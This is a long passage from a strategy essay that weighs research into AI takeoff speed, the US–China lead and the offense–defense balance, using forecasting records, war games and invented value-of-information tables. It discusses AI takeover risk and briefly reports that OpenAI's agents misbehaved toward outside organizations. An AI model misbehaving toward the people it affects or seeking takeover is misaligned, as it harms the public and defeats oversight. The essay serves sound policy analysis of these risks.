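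Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%, which is a worrying error for anyone planning defenses. Forecasts can also become outdated within a few months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a prediction she made in January about the length of software tasks AI could complete looked too conservative by early March.

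The forecasting record supports expecting AI's abilities to improve faster than superforecasters predict, but it gives much less reason to expect society to change faster than they predict. Todd's median prediction for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high, and he and most other forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd's results also count against the ranking in *Conditional Trees*, because all eight raters came from the group that has done worst at predicting AI. The experts in that study cared more about questions on advanced abilities and alignment, while the superforecasters cared more about those on concrete harm.

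### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI could do much of this work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. A funder could now cheaply get all 600 estimates in the earlier example from an AI system.

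But those estimates would be conditional, and AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. AI systems, like humans, are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year.

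Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a government. Suppose governments usually pause AI development only when their systems start to look dangerous. Catastrophes might then be more common after pauses than without them, even if every pause reduced the risk. A forecaster asked how likely a catastrophe is "if the United States pauses" could correctly give a high number, and a careless reader would conclude that pausing was a mistake.

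The Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which they could not do with a real takeoff. They can then check whether an AI system correctly predicted the effect of that decision.

### Planning when the forecast stays wide

If forecasters can't narrow the range in time, decision-makers have to plan for all of it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes this case about when transformative AI will arrive. His median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years away to a hundred. He thinks a policymaker who hears such a forecast is likely to make the mistake of either picking whichever date she likes, since the experts can't rule it out, or waiting until they know more. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events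 are so close that only blunt responses are left.

He recommends hedging against an early arrival, for which the world is least prepared, while continuing work that takes years to pay off. If there is time, founding a research field or training new experts can achieve far more than a quick project. He worries that people already working on AI safety may be betting on short timelines rather than just hedging against them.

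Ord writes about the start date, but much of his advice also applies to takeoff speed. A funder who accepted Lifland's figures could spend some money on emergency plans for a takeoff of less than a year, and some on inspectors and institutions that would be useful only in a longer one. A four-year training program could still be useful even if takeoff lasts a year, because takeoff may not begin for three years or more.

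Governments can hedge less, because racing and halting are hard to combine. But a country can prepare for a halt while it races, by developing monitoring equipment and drafting laws. The expense is small compared with the harm of choosing the wrong strategy for the whole takeoff.

### How AI war games work

War games are mainly useful for showing what people do when others can respond, which is hard to predict by thinking about one side at a time. They don't produce probabilities.

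The longest-running AI game with published results is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons from 43 games over four years. Usually four teams play, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). A game takes four or five hours. The designers also built an online version but learned more from in-person games.

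RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and follow a fixed crisis. Players act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear about an emergency, discuss options and recommend a response. Girven reported that by October 2025 the team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. A typical session therefore had 13 or 14 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

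The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop game. In one session, the leading developer kept its best model private for a time, and a single AI system with nearly half of the world's compute pulled far ahead. In another phase, the public also had frontier models, but this hardly changed the outcome. The players representing China never pushed hard for an early deal, although one participant thought afterward that such a deal might have been their best chance.

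### What players do, and what they miss

In Intelligence Rising, races between teams repeatedly made the situation less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Companies' interests often conflicted with those of their own governments. Two-country models, including several built by economists, leave out this conflict because they treat each country as a single player. A government that decides to pause still has to persuade or compel its companies.

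RAND's Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the choice between racing and halting. American intelligence agencies tell players that China has begun a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities, within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six game sessions. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had and whether they expected the first country to reach AGI to keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage favored aggressive action, even if it made a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about AI itself were willing to trade part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

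This is direct evidence about which unknowns people consider relevant when they have to choose. Takeoff speed and the durability of the lead mattered, but so did beliefs about how dangerous AI is to everyone, including its owner. The offense–defense balance is less prominent in the summary, perhaps because the scenario was about a race and contained no attack.

Players also had to judge whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the American company's system was as capable as the company said, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such questions quickly. A real president would have the same problem. If nobody in government can check a company's results within days, even an excellent measure of the lead or of takeoff speed won't reach the people making the decision.

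Another RAND scenario, Viral Uplift, concerns biological risk. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among other measures, better outbreak surveillance, monitoring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. A funder could use these proposals as a list of gaps to fill. The game can't show how many lives any of them would save, because it doesn't test real vaccines or filters against real pathogens.

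### What the designers have already decided

War games can't show how fast takeoff will be, because their designers usually set the speed in advance. Intelligence Rising has fast progress by design, and RAND's scenario gave players a 12-month program. A game with a ten-year takeoff would probably have produced more treaties and elections, but it would have been equally weak evidence about the real speed.

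Designers also decide how large the American lead is, whether inspectors can catch a cheater, and how often a cyberattack succeeds. If players in Intelligence Rising find that cooperation prevents catastrophe, that may be partly because the rules made racing dangerous. The game is most informative about choices the rules left to players, such as whether to race even though they understood the danger.

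A war game can also skew its players' forecasts. Someone who has spent an afternoon playing through a one-year takeoff may leave thinking that such a fast takeoff is likely, although the speed was only an assumption. Designers could reduce this risk by telling players why they chose the speed, or by having the same group play a slow version afterward.

### Small samples and the wrong players

Fifty-two sessions across nine scenarios is about six per scenario. Even if players chose to race in all six sessions of one scenario, the true share of groups that would do so could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four sessions, and the published summaries of other individual RAND scenarios cover similar numbers.

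Small samples are less of a problem when the aim is to find out what could happen. A surprising move that one group in ten would make has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in six games, and a 99% chance in 43. One appearance is enough to warn a planner. A few dozen games can therefore reveal a loophole in an agreement, but six are too few to estimate how often a rival would use it.

Those calculations assume that the games are independent, but they often aren't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the games they analyzed, and that players tended to come in clusters from similar backgrounds. The 43 games may therefore provide much less information than 43 independent games would.

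AI could supply more games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a platform that uses language models to play open-ended war games or assist human players. Running a thousand automated games would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but it would not reduce bias, since a model that portrays Chinese leaders inaccurately would probably do so in every game.

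The more serious criticism is that the players aren't the people who would make the real decisions. Americans who play China's leaders may act on American ideas about China. Players also know that nobody will die if they get it wrong, and they won't have to face voters, party rivals or shareholders afterward.

Game designers have partly addressed this. RAND recruits policymakers, people from industry and researchers, so some players may later advise on real decisions. Governments have also taken part directly. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the think tank CIGI, describes a full-day scenario exercise that CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held in spring 2025. Such participation helps games represent the home side but not the rival, whose officials rarely take part.

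An AI system might play the rival instead. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 test with NATO defense attachés in an imagined Arctic crisis. Researchers tested whether an ordinary commercial system, with some extra prompting and information about national priorities, could credibly simulate a state. Credibility is a weak test, however, because the attachés can only compare the AI's moves with what they already expect. Joint games with Chinese experts would be a better check, even if those experts didn't speak for their government.

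### Which method suits which unknown?

| Method | Takeoff speed | Lead | Offense–defense balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting questions | Poor, because the answer comes during takeoff | Fair for the public lag a year ahead, poor for catch-up time | Fair for software, poor for biology |
| AI Futures Model | Best available, but very wide | Little help, because it follows the leading developer | No help |
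| War games | No help with the speed, good for responses to it | No help with the size, good for responses to it | Good for finding missing defenses, poor for their effect |

Forecasting works best where people quickly find out whether they were right and can learn from it. Forecasters can do this with the public lag between American and Chinese models, because new test scores arrive every few weeks. They can't check forecasts of catch-up time, which is how long China would need to draw level if the United States stopped, unless the United States actually stops. For software security, they could predict how many flaws attackers will exploit next year or how long repairs will take. Successful biological attacks are too rare for forecasters to learn from their results in the same way.

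War games are better suited to testing whether knowing a fact would change a choice. Designers could borrow the method of the Freeciv experiments and run the same crisis many times while changing one fact. For example, they could tell half of the groups that takeoff will last one year and the other half that it will last ten. If the first half race and the second half negotiate, takeoff speed matters to that choice, at least to the players. If both halves do the same thing, the money might be better spent on studying something else.

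If changing the takeoff speed in a game raised the share of groups that choose to pause from 50% to 80%, designers would need about 78 games, 39 at each speed, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same games could also test lead size and the offense–defense balance if designers set all three at random in every game. Detecting effects that appear only in combination, such as when a long lead coincides with a fast takeoff, would take many more games. At RAND's usual game size and length, 78 games would take about 2,100 player hours, one and a half times as many as its first 52 sessions.

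## Which of the three is most worth studying once accuracy and timing count?

Takeoff speed could matter more to the choice of strategy than lead size or the offense–defense balance and still be a poor subject for research, because the evidence about it is weak and may come too late. The example below uses made-up numbers to show how importance, accuracy and timing trade off, though the direction of each effect follows the usual arguments about the four strategies.

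### Four strategies and three unknowns

A government estimates the percentage chance that each strategy leads to a good outcome. Each unknown then raises or lowers that chance.

| | Racing | Halting | Diffusing | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 50 | 52 | 46 | 51 |
| If takeoff is fast | −4 | +6 | −8 | −8 |
| If the lead is long | +8 | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| If AI favors offense | +1 | +4 | −12 | −3 |

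The signs reverse in the opposite case, so a slow takeoff adds 4 points to racing and subtracts 6 from halting. Each unknown is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others.

A fast takeoff makes diffusing and defending less effective, because both need time to work, and makes a halt more valuable. A long lead makes racing more likely to succeed and gives the leader more to lose by diffusing. If AI favors offense, released weights do much more damage.

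Without further information, the government should halt, which gives a 52% chance of a good outcome. The next table shows what the government should do after learning one fact for certain.

| Fact learned | Racing | Halting | Diffusing | Defensive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | 46 | 58 | 38 | 43 | Halting |
| Takeoff is slow | 54 | 46 | 54 | 59 | Defensive |
| AI favors offense | 51 | 56 | 34 | 48 | Halting |
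| AI favors defense | 49 | 48 | 58 | 54 | Diffusing |
| The lead is long | 58 | 54 | 40 | 52 | Racing |
| The lead is short | 42 | 50 | 52 | 50 | Diffusing |

If the government learns the takeoff speed, it scores 58 half the time and 59 the other half, for an average of 58.5. It averages 52 without learning any of the three, so knowing the takeoff speed is worth 6.5 points. By the same calculation, knowing the offense–defense balance is worth 5.0 points (57 − 52) and knowing the lead size is worth 3.0 (55 − 52).

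Takeoff speed is most worth studying because it affects two nearly equal strategies in opposite directions. Halting starts one point ahead of the defensive strategy but ends up 13 points behind it if takeoff is slow. The offense–defense balance has the largest single effect in the example, 12 points on diffusing, but diffusing starts six points behind halting, so the first six points only bring it level. Lead size is least worth studying, even though either answer would change the government's choice, because switching gains only four points in one case and two in the other.

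### What weaker evidence is worth

Suppose evidence about takeoff is right 65% of the time. A finding of fast takeoff then leaves a 35% chance that takeoff is slow, so the expected effect on each strategy is 65% − 35% = 30% of the figure in the first table. After a finding of fast takeoff, halting rises by 1.8 points to 53.8. After a finding of slow takeoff, the defensive strategy rises by 2.4 points to 53.4. The average of these two scores is 53.6, which is 1.6 points above halting's score without the evidence. The evidence is therefore worth a quarter of what certainty would be worth.

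| Unknown | Accuracy | Best choice after each finding | Value of the evidence | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 95% | Racing (57.2) if long, diffusing (51.4) if short | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Takeoff speed | 65% | Halting (53.8) if fast, defensive (53.4) if slow | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Offense–defense balance | 70% | Halting (53.6) if offense, defensive (52.2) if defense | 0.9 | 5.0 |

Studying the size of the AI lead moves from last place to first. Studying the offense–defense balance loses more than four-fifths of its value, because its value with perfectly accurate evidence came from discovering that diffusing was safe. With evidence that is right only 70% of the time, the government would settle for the defensive strategy rather than risk diffusing. Diffusing becomes the best choice only when the evidence is right at least 78% of the time.

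To match the 2.3 points for lead size, evidence on takeoff speed would have to be right 70% of the time, only five percentage points more than the example assumes. Evidence on the offense–defense balance would have to be right 83% of the time.

The lead's first place is just as fragile. If evidence about the lead is right less than 90% of the time, it is worth less than the takeoff evidence, and at 80% its value falls to 0.8, the lowest of the three. Analysts could plausibly reach 95% accuracy on the public lag between Chinese and American models, at least on whether it is more or less than a year. But a government deciding whether to pause needs to know the catch-up time, which nobody can estimate nearly as well. The example supports studying the lead first only if analysts can measure what the government needs to know.

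Anyone can also read most of the public lag from test scores already, so the government may have evidence on the lead before it commissions any research. In that case, further work on the lead could add at most 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 for evidence on the offense–defense balance and 0.75 for evidence on takeoff speed. The gains from balance and takeoff evidence would be almost equal if both kinds of evidence were right 70% of the time.

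### Could better evidence on takeoff reach 70%?

The available indicators conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Suppose two independent sources are each right 65% of the time. If they disagree, the government is back at even odds. If they agree, the probability that they are right rises to about 78%. Because they would often disagree, having two such sources is worth 1.8 points, only 0.2 more than having one. A third would bring the total to 2.6 points, more than the value of studying the lead.

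But real sources aren't independent. Anthropic and Epoch test many of the same models, and both measure only today's pace, so they could agree completely and still be wrong about how long takeoff will last.

Company records might provide a different kind of evidence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it improves AI capability, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. In the paper's example, a company puts 64% of its compute into capability research, 19% into serving customers and 4% into other research, such as safety. If capability started to rise faster while the compute for research grew at its old rate, outsiders would have better reason to think that AI was speeding up the research.

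The logs have weaknesses too. Many jobs serve both safety and capability, and Larsen and Dean count all of these as capability work because they can't define the difference precisely. A company could also hide some of its chips. Still, the same audits would help enforce almost any limit on AI research, so they would be useful even if they revealed little about takeoff.

### Changing the scores and the odds

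The ranking depends heavily on how much the lead affects racing's score. If a long lead adds 20 points to racing instead of 8, racing scores 70 when the lead is long, and diffusing still scores 52 when it is short. Certainty about the lead is then worth 61 − 52 = 9.0 points, more than certainty about takeoff speed. The lead ranks above takeoff speed once its effect on racing exceeds 15 points.

LawAI gives a reason to expect a large effect. A country with a clear lead and little to lose would be foolish not to pursue global dominance, but a country at rough parity with its rival must take seriously the chance of being permanently dominated. If it dislikes that risk, it should be less willing to race. That is what a cautious country should want, but two frightened countries may act differently. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, near-equal rivals are the most likely to race, because each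 fears the other's victory.

People who disagree about whether a long lead makes racing better or worse can still agree to study the lead. If a long lead made racing 8 points worse and a short one made it 8 points better, certainty about the lead would be worth 4.0 points, slightly more than before.

The starting probability of a fast takeoff changes the results even more. The table varies only this probability and keeps the accuracy of all the evidence the same.

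| Chance of fast takeoff | Choice without evidence | Value of takeoff evidence | Value of balance evidence | Value of lead evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Defensive | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | Halting | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 80% | Halting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 80% should halt regardless of what any one of these studies finds. Someone who puts it at 20% should ignore the takeoff study, because even a result pointing to fast takeoff would raise the chance only to 32%, and halting isn't the best choice until the chance reaches 46%. But that person might still switch to racing or diffusing after learning how large the lead is.

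### Answers that come too late

Evidence can't improve an irreversible choice that has already been made, so evidence with only some chance of arriving in time is worth proportionally less. Better evidence about takeoff speed will probably come later than evidence about the size of the lead, so the comparison between them depends on how likely the takeoff evidence is to arrive while the government can still use it.

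| Accuracy of takeoff evidence | Value if it arrives in time | Chance of arriving in time needed to match the lead's 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.6 | Can't match it |
| 70% | 2.3 | 100% |
| 80% | 3.7 | 62% |
| 95% | 5.8 | 40% |
| 100% | 6.5 | 35% |

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic estimate that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, according to IFP. METR's simple forecast is that AI will do over 99% of research tasks by 2032. A three-year research program would be useful if METR's forecast is right, but it would finish too late if the company leaders are right.

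Even when the answer arrives in time, waiting for it also lowers the chance of a good outcome. Suppose the chance falls by 0.2 points for each month of indecision. Evidence on the lead that takes one month is then worth 2.1 points after subtracting that loss. Evidence on takeoff that is right 80% of the time is worth more only if it takes less than eight months, or less than four if the chance falls by 0.5 points a month.

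How much harm a month's wait does depends on what the government does in the meantime. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress after AI automates its own research, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to build a more durable policy. A government that imposed the limit first could also study takeoff during the extra year, rather than using up time on study while companies continued at full speed.

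Slowing down while waiting may also shrink the lead less than it seems to. The AI Futures Project points out that it would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that rushing wastes time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays, though one company's setbacks don't show that a slower industry would lose no time.

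However, waiting longer exposes the world to other dangers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war, which superintelligent systems might later help prevent. If that added risk were 1% a year, waiting a year would lower the government's 52 by about half a point.

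A government can lose less from a late answer if its provisional strategy is easy to change. Perfect knowledge of takeoff would be worth about 3.3 points instead of 6.5 if it arrived when only half of the benefit from switching strategies was still available. Halting is the best provisional choice in the example. It is also fairly easy to reverse, unlike releasing weights, though a halt that relies on a treaty takes time to arrange.

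To deal with late evidence, IFP researchers propose agreeing in advance on what would trigger action. Their plan is to identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, set thresholds, and move people and chips to safety work or commercial products once companies cross them. The thresholds must be based on something inspectors can measure, and someone has to set them before the fast progress starts.

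### Can some questions wait until AI can answer them?

AI may soon be able to do much of this research. Some strategy researchers therefore argue that people should focus on questions that need answers before AI multiplies the field's capacity, perhaps a hundredfold. On this view, work today on questions that can wait will add almost nothing to what AI will do before those answers are needed.

The main reply is that AI's help may not come in time. AI could become excellent at engineering before it is good at strategy, outside researchers may lack access to the best systems, or politicians may need years to get used to an idea before acting on it. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, work done now keeps about half its value. At 90%, it keeps about a tenth. A question three times as important as the others would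 still deserve attention at 50%, but not at 90%.

The same reasoning applies to budgets. Suppose a funder has $9 million for two equally important questions, and AI has a 50% chance of answering one of them in time. If each doubling of the money spent on a question adds the same amount of progress, the funder should spend $3 million on that question and $6 million on the other. The disagreement over postponing is mostly about the probability. Supporters think it can easily exceed 90% for questions that arise late in takeoff, while critics think such confidence is rarely justified.

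Of the three unknowns, takeoff speed is the hardest to put off studying. AI that could settle the question would probably arrive when takeoff was near or under way, after people had made the decisions about treaties and monitoring equipment that depended on the answer. They could more safely leave the details of takeoff's last stage for later.

A precise measurement of the lead can wait, because a new model may make today's figure obsolete within weeks. But a government that wants to know a rival's catch-up time in 2028 needs to start arranging access to the evidence now, through intelligence on chips, ways to inspect data centers, and agreements with its own companies.

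How soon we need research on the offense–defense balance depends on how long the defense takes to build. AI systems could soon run thousands of contests between software attackers and maintainers, so some research on software may be much cheaper in a year. But whoever pays for defenses that take years to build needs to know now which ones would help.

### How the ranking changes with the decision-maker

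The example assumed a government could choose any of the four strategies. The table below keeps the same scores and evidence but, for each decision-maker, removes the strategies it can't realistically carry out.

| Decision-maker | Available strategies | Takeoff speed | Balance | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | Racing, diffusing, defensive | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Leading government | All four | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
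| Following government | Halting, diffusing, defensive | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Funder | Preparing a halt, defensive | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

**A leading company** should study the lead first. It can stop its own research but not its rivals', so a full halt isn't an option in the table. Evidence about takeoff loses nearly all its value because it no longer helps the company decide whether to halt. The company knows its own research speed better than outsiders do, but it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Even if its evidence on takeoff were right 80% of the time and its evidence on the lead only 75%, the evidence on the lead would be worth more, 1.25 points against 0.7.

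The company also has to decide whether to measure its lead over domestic rivals or over China. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute holds them back. If so, chip supply would be a better guide to the future gap than the latest test scores. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors' access to chips, but independent researchers also treat compute as a major part of the American advantage.

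**A leading government** has the most options, so the three uncertainties rank closest together for it. It too may be studying the wrong kind of lead. Parrack argues that America's research lead of a few months matters less than its compute advantage of about nine to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the compute ratio at roughly seven to one and the model lead at six to nine months.

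By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and still keep pace with China using a fraction of its own chips. Suppose the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each put half a unit into research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times as much as China.

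This strengthens the case that the United States could pause without losing its lead, but the argument has weak points, some of which Parrack raises. China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs apart, or export controls might fail. Having more chips also doesn't protect a country from its own AI. If Parrack is right, the government should spend less on refining estimates of the lag in months and more on finding out how many usable chips China will have in two or three years.

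The government should also consider who else will learn the answer. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, but may compete more when they learn that they are close.

**A following government** has more reason to study takeoff speed if it can't realistically win a race. China's approach shows why. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" plan in which China accepts a gap of one to two years in AI models while spending about a decade catching up in chip production. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan says Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals, and not to reach AGI.

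Such a plan makes sense in a slow takeoff, but a gap of a year or more could be decisive in a fast one. Strong evidence of a fast takeoff could therefore persuade Beijing to race, to seek an agreement sooner or to threaten the leader's data centers. Washington shouldn't assume that sharing such evidence would make China more cautious.

For a follower considering a deal, the size of the lead matters more than the 0.6 in the table suggests. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a much weaker follower, or one that is only moderately hostile to the leader, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A follower can't see the leader's unreleased models, so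 it may misjudge which of these situations it is in.

For a funder, takeoff speed is most worth studying because it determines whether monitoring equipment or physical defenses are the better purchase. A funder already committed to defenses should instead study the offense–defense balance, which helps decide which defenses to buy. In the example, a funder gains nothing from learning how long the lead is, however accurate the evidence, because the funder can't choose to race, and halting scores at least as well as the defensive strategy whether the lead is long or short.

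Takeoff speed also affects when to spend. Forethought thinks that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover have the most influence if AI automates its own research within a few years, while funders have more influence if that takes closer to ten. Money can grow while funders wait. At 15% growth a year, $100 million becomes about $200 million in five years. In a slow takeoff, funders might also be able to hire large numbers of AIs that do research at a human level. But if takeoff starts in two years and lasts only months, they may be unable to spend most of their money usefully, because it takes time to build organizations and train people.

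## Does some other unknown matter more than all three?

A government that knew the takeoff speed, the size of the lead and the offense–defense balance exactly could still not know whether to race or halt, because it wouldn't know whether anyone could control the AI it was building. Some strategy researchers therefore start with how hard alignment is. Others start with how soon very powerful AI will arrive, or with whether a halt is possible.

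### Choosing by alignment difficulty and timelines

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies. Cooperative development means regulating AI at home and abroad while companies and governments build defenses, because dangerous capabilities are expected to spread eventually. Strategic advantage means that the United States or a small coalition takes close control of its AI companies and races for a dominant position. A global moratorium stops work everywhere above some level of capability, mainly by controlling chips and large training runs. Strategic advantage is a form of racing, a moratorium is a form of halting, and cooperative development is closest to a defensive strategy.

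They rate alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1–3, current training methods are good enough. At 4–7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal activity. At 8–10, developers need fundamentally new approaches, or the problem has no solution. They measure timelines to the point when AI can replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

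| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development, with strategic advantage still a contender | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least below 10 years | Cooperative development |

If AI is more than 20 years away, regulators have time to learn and researchers may find a new approach to alignment. If alignment is easy but time is short, the main dangers are misuse and hostile rivals, which a single dominant project might contain. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody could control the result. A moratorium can make sense even when alignment is easy if AI arrives extremely soon (2027, in their example), since society would have no time to adapt.

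The map shows only how these two unknowns would sway someone who had no initial preference among the strategies. It also assumes that all three strategies are feasible, though Martin and colleagues consider a moratorium the hardest to bring about. They prefer cooperative development when in doubt, because a country can switch from it to either of the others but can't easily leave an arms race.

Kokotajlo's median date for automating AI research is now about two years away. For anyone who expects very powerful AI soon after that, the left-hand column applies. In that column, cooperative development is never the best strategy, and the choice between racing and halting depends largely on how difficult alignment is. Ord's range is much wider, so any column could apply for someone who shares it.

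### How much does one unknown reveal about another?

The map doesn't include takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance. Martin and colleagues discuss them separately, and expect takeoff speed to vary with timelines and the offense–defense balance to vary with alignment difficulty.

Their reason for the first link is that a longer wait implies a more gradual climb from today's AI. The link is nearly true by definition if takeoff includes that climb. But if takeoff begins when AI automates its own research, a 15-year wait could still end in a six-month takeoff.

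Forethought gives better reasons to expect an earlier takeoff to be faster. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, chip designs or chip production, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated earlier. An early takeoff would therefore be driven mostly by software improvements and move quickly. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, takeoff would both start later and move more slowly.

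Timelines still only loosely predict takeoff speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that reaching AGI soon is consistent with a gradual takeoff. Takeoff speed also depends on why AI is delayed. If AI arrives late because research is hard, takeoff will probably be slow. But if it arrives late because governments agreed to stop research while chip factories kept running, the unused chips could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ended.

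Suppose an early and a late start are equally likely, and takeoff has a 65% chance of being fast after an early start and a 35% chance after a late one. Knowing the start date would then be as useful for judging takeoff speed as a study that is right 65% of the time. Such a study was worth 1.6 points in the earlier example with four strategies. Once the start date was known, a takeoff study of the same accuracy would add only 0.2 points, as the second source did in that example.

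The link between alignment difficulty and the offense–defense balance is weaker. Martin and colleagues argue that if alignment is hard, defenders can't rely on their own AI and have to fight misaligned systems as well as human attackers. But how quickly hospitals install software updates, or how long a vaccine takes to reach people, has little to do with alignment. Unreliable AI would hinder attackers too. Their argument that short timelines favor offense is more convincing, because defenses take longer to spread than attacks.

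Timelines are also evidence about the lead. Forethought thinks the United States will very likely be ahead if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, sees a substantial possibility of a Chinese lead if it happens by 2035, and considers the two countries about equally likely to lead if it happens by 2045. A good forecast of the start date would therefore weakly predict all three unknowns, which makes separate research on each less valuable.

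### How likely must hard alignment be to justify a moratorium?

One reader of the analysis objected that nobody knows which situation they are in. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favor stopping, because misalignment would do far more harm than an unnecessary moratorium. The reply was that uncertainty does strengthen the case for a moratorium, but a half-successful one could be worse than none, because if it slowed only the most careful developers, they would lose the lead they needed to build defenses.

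We can test both claims with invented scores. Going ahead scores 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard. A moratorium that holds scores 80 in both cases, rather than 100, because it delays the benefits of AI. A moratorium that fails scores 70 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard. The table shows how likely it must be that alignment is hard for attempting a moratorium to be better than going ahead.

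| Chance that the moratorium holds | If a successful one costs 20 points | If it costs only 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 20% | 64% | 57% |
| 10% | 78% | 74% |

The reader is right if a moratorium would certainly hold, because estimates of the danger, a rough stand-in for the chance of hard alignment, then fall on both sides of the 20% threshold. Gan cites medians of 5–10% from surveys of AI researchers, a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and the 75% estimate from the AI Futures Project. If the moratorium had only a 10% chance of holding, none of these estimates would be high enough to justify attempting it.

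However, that result depends entirely on the damage a failed attempt would do. If failure did no harm, the threshold would stay at 20% no matter how unlikely success was. A treaty that nobody signs may do little damage, but one that countries sign and then secretly break could do a lot. Plan A's provision for destroying new chips if the deal collapses is meant to limit that damage.

People also disagree about how harmful delay would be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without medical advances that it might bring. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If a successful moratorium subtracted 60 points instead of 20, even one that was sure to hold would be justified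 only if there were at least a 60% chance that alignment is hard. Someone who also counts future generations would consider delay much less harmful.

### Dangerous AI and slow safety research

"Hard alignment" can mean that AI is very dangerous, or that safety research makes little progress. A temporary pause is useful only if safety research is productive, and Gan calls that productivity the "one number that nobody knows".

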